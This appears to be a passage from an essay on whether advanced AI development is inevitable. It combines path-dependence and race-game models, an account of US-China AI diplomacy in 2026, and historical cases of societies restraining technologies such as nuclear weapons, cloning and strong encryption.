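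The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is also weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues need. Both societies had developed farming and government, but only the Spanish had iron tools, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. Similar inventions appeared in both places, sometimes thousands of years apart. This is some evidence that technology develops in a common direction, but a government can't use it to predict whether a technology will arrive in ten years or two hundred.

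### How a small lead can decide the outcome

Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that how technology develops still matters even if its general direction is inevitable. Keller gives the example of the British Empire, arguing that Britain was always going to lose it, but that India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, while Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully.

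Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early and sometimes accidental events determine which of several outcomes prevails. W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, published in 1989, shows how this can happen. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers, for instance because its makers gain experience or more people write software for it. Arthur calls this increasing returns.

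Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. A buyer's favorite is worth $10 to them at the start and the other is worth $7.50, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds $1 to its value. At first everyone buys their favorite. But if A gets three purchases ahead, it is worth 50 cents more than B even to a buyer whose favorite is B, so everyone buys A from then on.

Technologies A and B begin with equal chances of winning. If the first buyer prefers A, its chance rises to two in three, and if the second buyer does too, it rises to five in six. On average, it takes nine purchases for one technology to win. Someone who knew everything about both technologies but not the order of the buyers could predict that one would take over, but not which.

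The better technology can also lose. Suppose that everyone initially values A at $10 and B at $4, but each purchase of A adds $1 to its value and each purchase of B adds $3. Four purchases would raise B to $16 but A to only $14. But the first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and nobody ever tries B.

This could have happened with the Transformer, which had the early advantage of suiting existing chips. Many other designs may also work. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search through an enormous number of possible arrangements, of which inventors can try only a few. If people had tried different arrangements early on, they might now be building a different kind of AI.

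However, every buyer in Arthur's model buys either A or B, so the model explains how accidents can determine the form of a technology, but not how people could end up with neither. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a similar view of technology in general. He thinks path dependence is strong enough for policy to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that major ones will tend to appear eventually in some form.

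### Three decisions about language models

Drago argues that modern AI came from choices that might have gone differently. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, though Drago says this was not the most profitable choice. Suppose Google had kept it secret and nobody else had found anything as good. With compute growing fourfold a year, competitors using LSTMs would have taken about four years to make up the 350-fold difference, if they could have afforded to. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, because attention, the Transformer's main mechanism, had already appeared in published work on translation in 2014.

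OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with wealthy donors pledging $1 billion and expecting no financial return. It then spent unusually large sums training ever larger language models. Google's DeepMind was already trying to build general AI, and that effort did not depend on OpenAI. But DeepMind was best known for programs that learned to play games, and without OpenAI, developers might have taken longer to find out how much they could gain from scaling up language models.

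In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Drago, most people at the company did not expect it to succeed. Google and Anthropic already had similar models but had held back from a general release. Google had announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. ChatGPT's release is probably the clearest case in AI of one developer doing what others had declined to do. By the spring of 2023, Google and Anthropic had released chatbots too.

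Drago credits the release of ChatGPT with starting the AI investment boom, and thinks that decisions like this have brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that forecasters now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. But a change in forecasts doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. The boom also can't explain GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by August 2022, before it released ChatGPT. The claim that such decisions brought general AI closer by months or a few years, rather than decades, seems easier to defend.

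These decisions may have mattered so much because few people saw how important language models would become. In Clancy's terms, they were more important in retrospect than in prospect. But large companies and governments now spend heavily on AI because they expect it to be important, so an idea that one researcher misses has a much better chance of occurring to another.

### How much difference does one developer make?

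The number of developers affects how much it matters when one of them stops. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of building advanced AI in some period, and that their chances are independent. If there are n developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of building a system, the chance that at least one builds it is about 10% with two developers and about 64% with twenty. If one of the two withdraws, the chance falls to 5%, but if one of the twenty withdraws, it falls only to about 62%. A developer with many competitors can therefore truthfully say that withdrawing alone would barely change the chance, though if all twenty withdrew, it would fall to zero.

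AI developers are far from independent. They use similar methods, buy chips from the same few suppliers and often raise money from the same investors. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. A problem with the common approach could therefore stop all of them, so the number of developers overstates the number of independent attempts.

Suppose no developer can succeed unless one condition holds, such as their shared method being good enough. If the condition has a 50% chance of holding, and each developer then has a 10% chance of success, each has a 5% chance overall. The overall chance is also 5% if the condition has a 10% chance of holding and each developer then has a 50% chance of success.

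| Developers (invented figures, 5% chance each) | Independent | Shared condition, 50% likely to hold | Shared condition, 10% likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 43.9% | 10.0% |

In the last column, going from five developers to twenty adds almost nothing, because the result depends almost entirely on the shared condition. In that case, having many developers is weaker evidence that advanced AI will arrive soon, and one of them dropping out matters even less. Anyone who wanted to change the outcome would do better to work on the shared condition, and the supply of advanced chips is easier to influence than whether a method works.

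The calculation assumes that the remaining developers carry on as before when one withdraws. But the staff and customers of the developer that withdrew might move to a competitor, giving it more talent and money. On the other hand, developers learn from each other's products and publications, so if the leader stopped, those behind it would have less to copy and might slow down. ChatGPT's success sped up other companies by showing them that there was a large market for chatbots.

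## Does rivalry between companies and states remove the choice?

Developers who worry about advanced AI may keep building it because they expect a competitor to finish if they stop, and governments can reason the same way about each other. Vinge made this argument in 1993. He thought superhuman intelligence would come if it was possible at all, even if every government in the world understood and feared the threat. Advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

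Vinge reasoned similarly about safety. He expected that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the more dangerous design. Yet he thought people were free to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, though it may not be clear which push is right.

Vinge's argument depends on there being "someone else" who is free to build AI if one country bans it. If all governments enforced a ban, only people working in secret would be left. Secret work was easier to imagine in 1993 than it is now, when training a leading model takes a huge data center. Vinge assumed that frightened governments would keep competing, but he didn't explain why they couldn't agree to stop.

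### Years and centuries

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism by which rivalry might remove the choice to refuse a technology, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete through war and trade. Those that adopt powerful technologies tend to become richer and stronger, while those that refuse tend to lose ground until they copy their rivals or fall under their control. Eventually, most surviving societies have adopted the technologies, whether or not their people wanted to.

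Japan's rulers, for example, severely restricted contact with Europe from the 1630s, and the country gradually fell far behind in industry and weapons. For two centuries this did it little military harm. Then American warships arrived in 1853 and within a year had forced Japan to open two ports. The government that took power in 1868 built railways, shipyards and a modern army as quickly as it could. In the 1700s Japan's rulers were free to refuse foreign technology, but over the whole period competition mattered more than their refusal.

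Dafoe argued that determinism and choice can both be real, at different scales. Competition may allow only a few paths over centuries and across many societies, even though people in a particular company or ministry make decisions over several years that could go either way. If he is right, the theory supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive some day, but it is little help in predicting whether that happens in 2030 or 2130.

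The mechanism also works only if some societies adopt a technology while others refuse it. Refusing to build advanced AI puts nobody behind if nobody else builds it. An agreement among all the countries able to build it would therefore remove the pressure until one of them broke the agreement.

Competition between states also varies in intensity over time. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders speed up the adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They find that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among several states than when it is concentrated in a few. The pressure on governments thus depends partly on their relations with one another, which they can change.

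How quickly a technology affects military power also matters. Steam engines and electricity affected it slowly, and largely by making whole economies more productive, so a country could adopt them several years late without losing a war. Advanced AI might leave less time to catch up, especially if AI systems were doing much of the research. A government that expects this will be more afraid of falling behind.

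### How rivalry affects caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety competitors would give up to win. In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

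A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Every team then chooses the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

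s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with µ, because a high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these results when µ is 2:

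| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how strong they are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When every team also knows how strong the others are, the leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind. AI companies publish their models' test scores but keep many of their methods secret, so they probably fall between the last two columns.

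More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Somebody always builds AI in this model, because the teams can choose how careful to be but not whether to take part. The model gives good reason to think that rivalry makes developers less careful, and that reducing enmity would help. It can't be used to judge whether rivals could agree not to build AI at all.

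### Two games

A simpler game does include that option. Two sides, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, in invented units.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Economists call this game the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back won't change the outcome unless someone can enforce the promise, since each side gains by breaking it. People usually have this game in mind when they say that competition makes AI unstoppable.

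Now suppose that the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it, so that racing alone is worth only 2.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to race if B races, but if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a deer only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in this game because neither side gains by switching alone.

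A's best choice depends on p, the chance that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, when p is at least 50%. So two sides that prefer restraint might still race because each thinks the other probably will.

The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs. If falling behind were less harmful, so that holding back alone was worth 0.5 instead of 0, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B would hold back. More competitors make restraint harder. If A has five independent rivals and any one of them can spoil the restraint by racing, each must be about 87% likely to hold back to give a 50% chance that all five do.

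### Which game describes AI?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that people assume AI is an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her version of an arms race, a side loses one unit by building, but takes the other side's ten units if it builds alone. Building is then always the better choice. But if building AI were certain to destroy everyone, nobody who understood this would build it, even if a rival was about to.

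She then considered a case in between, where building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, which would make each side lose ten units. Building alone is worth −1 on average, worse than the 0 each side gets if neither builds. If both build, each gets −6, which is still better than the −10 a side gets by holding back while its rival builds. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt.

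Grace's payoffs also show how dangerous AI must be before the two sides no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of destruction is d, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, which is positive only when d is below 45%. If the rival builds, building too is worth −1 − 10d, against −10 for holding back, so building is the better choice until d reaches 90%. The result changes a lot if everyone dying is ten times as bad as losing to a rival. It also changes if each side's project adds an independent risk, whereas Grace assumes that a second builder adds no danger.

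| Assumptions | Racing always pays | Best to match the rival | Holding back always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's payoffs | risk below 45% | 45–90% | above 90% |
| Destruction ten times as bad | below 8% | 8–90% | above 90% |
| Destruction ten times as bad, and each project adds its own risk | below 8% | 8–9% | above 9% |

According to Grace, the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at about 5–10%. Someone who believed this figure should race under Grace's own payoffs, but would face a close decision under the payoffs in the other two rows. She stresses that all these numbers are made up and claims only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race. The calculation supports that claim, but it doesn't establish that AI is a stag hunt.

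Each side's beliefs about the risk matter more than the true figure. A government that thinks the danger is 1% will see a prisoner's dilemma and race. Even if its rival puts the danger at 30%, the rival's best reply under the assumptions in the first two rows is still to race. One skeptical government can therefore be enough to start a race. The worried government would do better to hold back only in the last row.

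Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, the opponent puts everything into capability, and half of the benefit of any safety work spills over to the other side. An unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims don't match its builders' aims, has a 7% chance of destroying everyone and a further 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre future. Under these assumptions, it is better to put everything into safety, even though this lets the opponent win, because the safety work makes the opponent's AI much less dangerous. This result depends heavily on the opponent using the safety research, which a hostile one might not do.

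Most companies and governments are racing, which fits a prisoner's dilemma but also fits a stag hunt, where both sides race if they expect each other to. Telling the games apart would require knowing what each side would do if it were confident that the other would stop, and nobody has yet put them in that position.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in his newsletter Obsolete that technology results from deliberate human choices, which people can influence. He is replying to a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "Technology happens because it is possible". Lovely is right, but his point does not answer the argument from competition. Both sides in a prisoner's dilemma choose freely and still end up racing. To get a different result, someone has to change the payoffs or enforce an agreement.

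The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a more relevant objection to the essay by Barnett and colleagues. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks their argument wrongly assumes it must stay that way. People could develop better ways of making decisions together, which would let a civilization choose among technologies. He sees a contest between people working on better coordination and people trying to automate all labor. However, he doesn't estimate how long better coordination would take, and institutions usually change slowly compared with the recent pace of AI.

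### A few companies in two countries

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) questions whether something so centralized could be inevitable. By Borretti's count, there are in effect two frontier AI companies. They are in the same city, spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make progress, and recruit from the same small group of researchers. Only two countries, the United States and China, are in the race. Many more countries once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them.

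Counting only two companies leaves out Google, as well as Chinese developers, who are only some months behind. Still, very few companies can train a leading model. Restraint is easier to arrange among five companies than among five hundred, though a single company that refuses can still undermine it.

Rivalry between companies in one country is also easier to control than rivalry between countries, because a government can change the companies' payoffs. Suppose two companies face the prisoner's dilemma above and their government imposes a fine of 2 units on any company that races. Racing alone is now worth 2 and racing together −1, so each company does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The companies don't have to trust each other as long as both believe the government will collect the fine. Companies that say they can't stop because of their competitors therefore have a reason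 to support a rule that applies to everyone.

Borretti thinks AI companies have too little political power to resist such a rule. This seems doubtful, given how much money they have and how strongly some politicians want their country to lead. The larger problem is that no authority can fine both the United States and China. A national rule would hold back only one country's companies, and opponents would say it gave the other country the lead.

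Borretti answers that if Americans can understand that superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither country has an interest in destroying itself. Grace adds that people who say the United States can't act because of China are thinking only about American choices. If only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. These replies are reasonable if each government believes the danger is serious, believes the other does too, and can find out if the other cheats.

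### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but progress was slow. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Then official talks on AI stopped. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was developing.

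Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office. Xi visited Washington in late September.

After the visit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both leaders also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence". The fact sheet did not define an incident. It was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other (Berkowitz,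 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The fact sheet gave one government's account of the meeting, and Beijing did not comment on it at first. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications the next day. They publicly committed to talk, but the agreement placed no limit on what either country could build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

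Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how their positions differed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

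The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that both leaders wanted people involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

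An agreement about military decisions would also leave both countries free to build any AI they liked, as long as people approved its major military actions. It is still some evidence against the view that rivals can never accept limits. However, Bessent was describing a conversation, and officials can drop or reinterpret a spoken understanding much more easily than a published text.

Talks like these could matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where each side needs to believe only that the other is more likely than not to hold back. But words alone provide limited reassurance, because a side that intends to race also has a reason to promise restraint. It gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, and its promise would sound just like a sincere one. Each government would need a way to check what the other was building, and neither announced one at the September or November summit.

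## Have societies held back valuable technologies before?

Societies can hold back a technology without a treaty between rivals. In her essay questioning whether AI is an arms race, Grace also argued that people turn down technologies all the time and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines are worthless, so nobody builds them, and she counts an AI that would probably destroy its builders among them.

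Supporters of the inevitability thesis mostly have valuable technologies in mind, so Grace listed some that people had slowed or avoided over worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Penicillin was neglected rather than deliberately held back, but its value still didn't guarantee that anyone would develop it quickly.

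Other researchers have collected more cases. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looks for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a broader list of about 160 candidates that includes delays and abandoned projects, but he warns that many need much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, he argues that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. His examples include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet.

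### Cloning and recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. Other scientists apparently complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists would still avoid the most dangerous experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

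The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months and did little harm. By 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin, and in the meantime patients could use insulin from pigs and cattle. Outsiders would have struggled to detect a secret experiment, but a biologist who ran one couldn't have published the results without revealing it.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the only lamb produced in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people, although the United States has no federal law against it and the United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration. A religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never provided evidence.

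Most people who want children have alternatives to cloning, such as fertility treatment, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption. A clinic could probably clone someone in secret, at least until somebody tested the child's DNA, but the doctor would risk prison and disgrace. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace notes that countries have largely avoided the genetic modification of people without an explicit agreement, even though it might make a country more competitive.

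### Nuclear power

Some countries have rejected nuclear power while others with similar technology adopted it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Jeffrey Heninger estimates how much such choices cost in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023).

In the United States, protesters blocked some nuclear plants, but regulation had a larger effect. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. Heninger supposes that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, this would save $16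 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 early deaths a year. The $20 figure is uncertain, and Heninger finds almost no direct saving if nuclear power replaces natural gas.

Germany's losses are better documented. Closing half of its nuclear plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 early deaths a year. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion. Germany still closed its last plants in 2023.

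Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power is easy to give up because coal, gas, oil and hydroelectric plants do the same job for nearly as little money. This is a fair point, since no country had to go without electricity. But holding back nuclear power also made the substitutes look better. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and with it the learning that had been reducing costs. A country that refuses a technology early may therefore find it easier to keep refusing.

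Restraint on a technology can weaken, even after decades, when demand grows. Technology companies that need power for AI are now among the main backers of an American nuclear revival, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

### Nuclear weapons

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Three years later President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud cites both in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* to show how inevitable the spread of the bomb once seemed. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and SIPRI (2026) counted about 12,187 warheads among them in January 2026.

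Most countries that developed some capacity to build nuclear weapons did not build them, but the proportion depends on how that capacity is defined. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) count 31 countries that developed the capacity between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten acquired weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's later book, as described in a review by Lodgaard, divides countries into three groups. Thirteen could produce only laboratory quantities of the necessary uranium or plutonium, ten could produce enough for at least one bomb but built none, and ten built weapons. So half of the twenty countries that could make enough material for a bomb built weapons.

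Countries that started a nuclear weapons program succeeded slightly more often than not. Bleek counts 31 states that explored the idea, 17 that launched programs and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its six warheads.

Robichaud gives several reasons why so few states went on to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up the bomb. Suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment, and states that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. He thinks the most important reason may be a norm against acquiring the weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped to establish. Large plants for making bomb material are hard to hide, but international inspectors at first missed secret work by Iraq, Romania and North Korea.

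American protection gave allies a substitute for their own nuclear weapons, which fits Mechanize's view that technologies with substitutes are easy to restrain. But that substitute existed only because governments created it, partly to keep their allies from building weapons, so whether a technology has a substitute can depend on policy.

Restraint over nuclear weapons came under strain in 2026. Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, reported that a few states refused to compromise at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in the spring. Sinaiee (2026), in *Calls to quit NPT grow in Iran*, reported that by September, a year after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, hardliners were calling for Iran to leave the treaty, while others opposed leaving. A survey covered in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News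 9/1/26* (2026) found that most South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons. In the foreword to Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), the former CIA deputy director Michael Morell expects more countries to move close to building them.

### Biological weapons

In 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, which cost $300 million a year according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The United States had little to lose because it already had nuclear weapons, and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Germs might also have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning biological weapons, but it included no inspections.

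The Soviet Union was massively expanding its own biological weapons program at that time, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the program, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the program's nominally civilian branch, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, 40,000 of them at Biopreparat (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).

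Other governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and details emerged only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. According to a National Defense University paper, most of what outsiders know came from former Biopreparat staff, and even its managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

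The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a state can hide a huge weapons effort for almost two decades, and that restraint can fail even when a technology offers no overwhelming advantage. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads and never used its biological weapons in a war.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, in most proposals by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has used it on a large scale, even though the main alternatives, cutting emissions and building sea defenses, are slower or more expensive. Heninger's companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefits to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

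Scientists were the first to hold back solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Until 2006 they had an informal taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared a year. Then the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 appeared a year. Outdoor experiments met stronger opposition. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, an alliance of campaign groups stopped one test in Britain, and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, stopped another in Sweden. *Opposition to geoengineering*, a timeline by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, records that the city council of Alameda, California, ended an experiment in brightening clouds over the sea in 2024.

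Opponents have since also won laws banning deployment in Tennessee and Florida, but private companies are already deploying the technology on a small scale, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). Other countries would notice a large program but could easily miss small releases.

Heninger's figures probably make geoengineering look more tempting than it was. Most of the benefit would go to the rest of the world, and he estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only around $10 billion a year. More than 40 experts also warned in 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and could have dangerous consequences. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) reports this warning but finds other scientists becoming more open to the idea. If the 40 experts are right, governments have not given up much, but opposition to experiments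 prevents anyone from testing whether they are.

### Strong encryption

In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Software companies could sell foreigners only products with weaker encryption, often using 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days by trying values on about 120 ordinary computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, so nobody could find it this way. Online shops and banks needed that level of security.

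Encryption software proved very difficult to control. Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters published the program as a printed book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it into a computer. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while giving officials a way to decode them, but customers didn't want it.

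Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same export rules as a precedent for controlling research, because they held back private use of cryptography until 1996. Both accounts are partly right, because the rules worked while few people outside governments wanted strong encryption, and failed once millions did and anyone could copy the software for almost nothing.

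### Mechanize's rule

| Technology | Expected gain | Substitutes | Could outsiders see violations? | Who enforced restraint | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, mainly new drugs | Some, such as animal insulin | Rarely, before publication | Scientists, then funders | Seven months, then years of safety rules | Redirected to safer methods |
| Human cloning | Small or slow | Fertility treatment, adoption | Rarely | National laws, scientists, doctors | Since 1997 | Stopped so far |
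| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year per country | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Yes | Voters and regulators | Decades | Stopped in Italy and Germany, slowed in the US |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened state | Protection by an ally | Partly | Major powers, inspectors | Since 1968 | Spread limited to a few states |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Rarely | Each government | Since 1969 in the US | Stopped in the US, failed in the Soviet Union |
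| Solar geoengineering | Up to trillions for the world, far less for one country | Emission cuts, sea defenses | Yes, at full scale | Scientists, campaigners, some states | Decades | Research slowed, no large-scale use |
| Strong encryption | Large, mainly online trade | Poor ones | Rarely | US government | Until the late 1990s | Slowed, then restraint failed |

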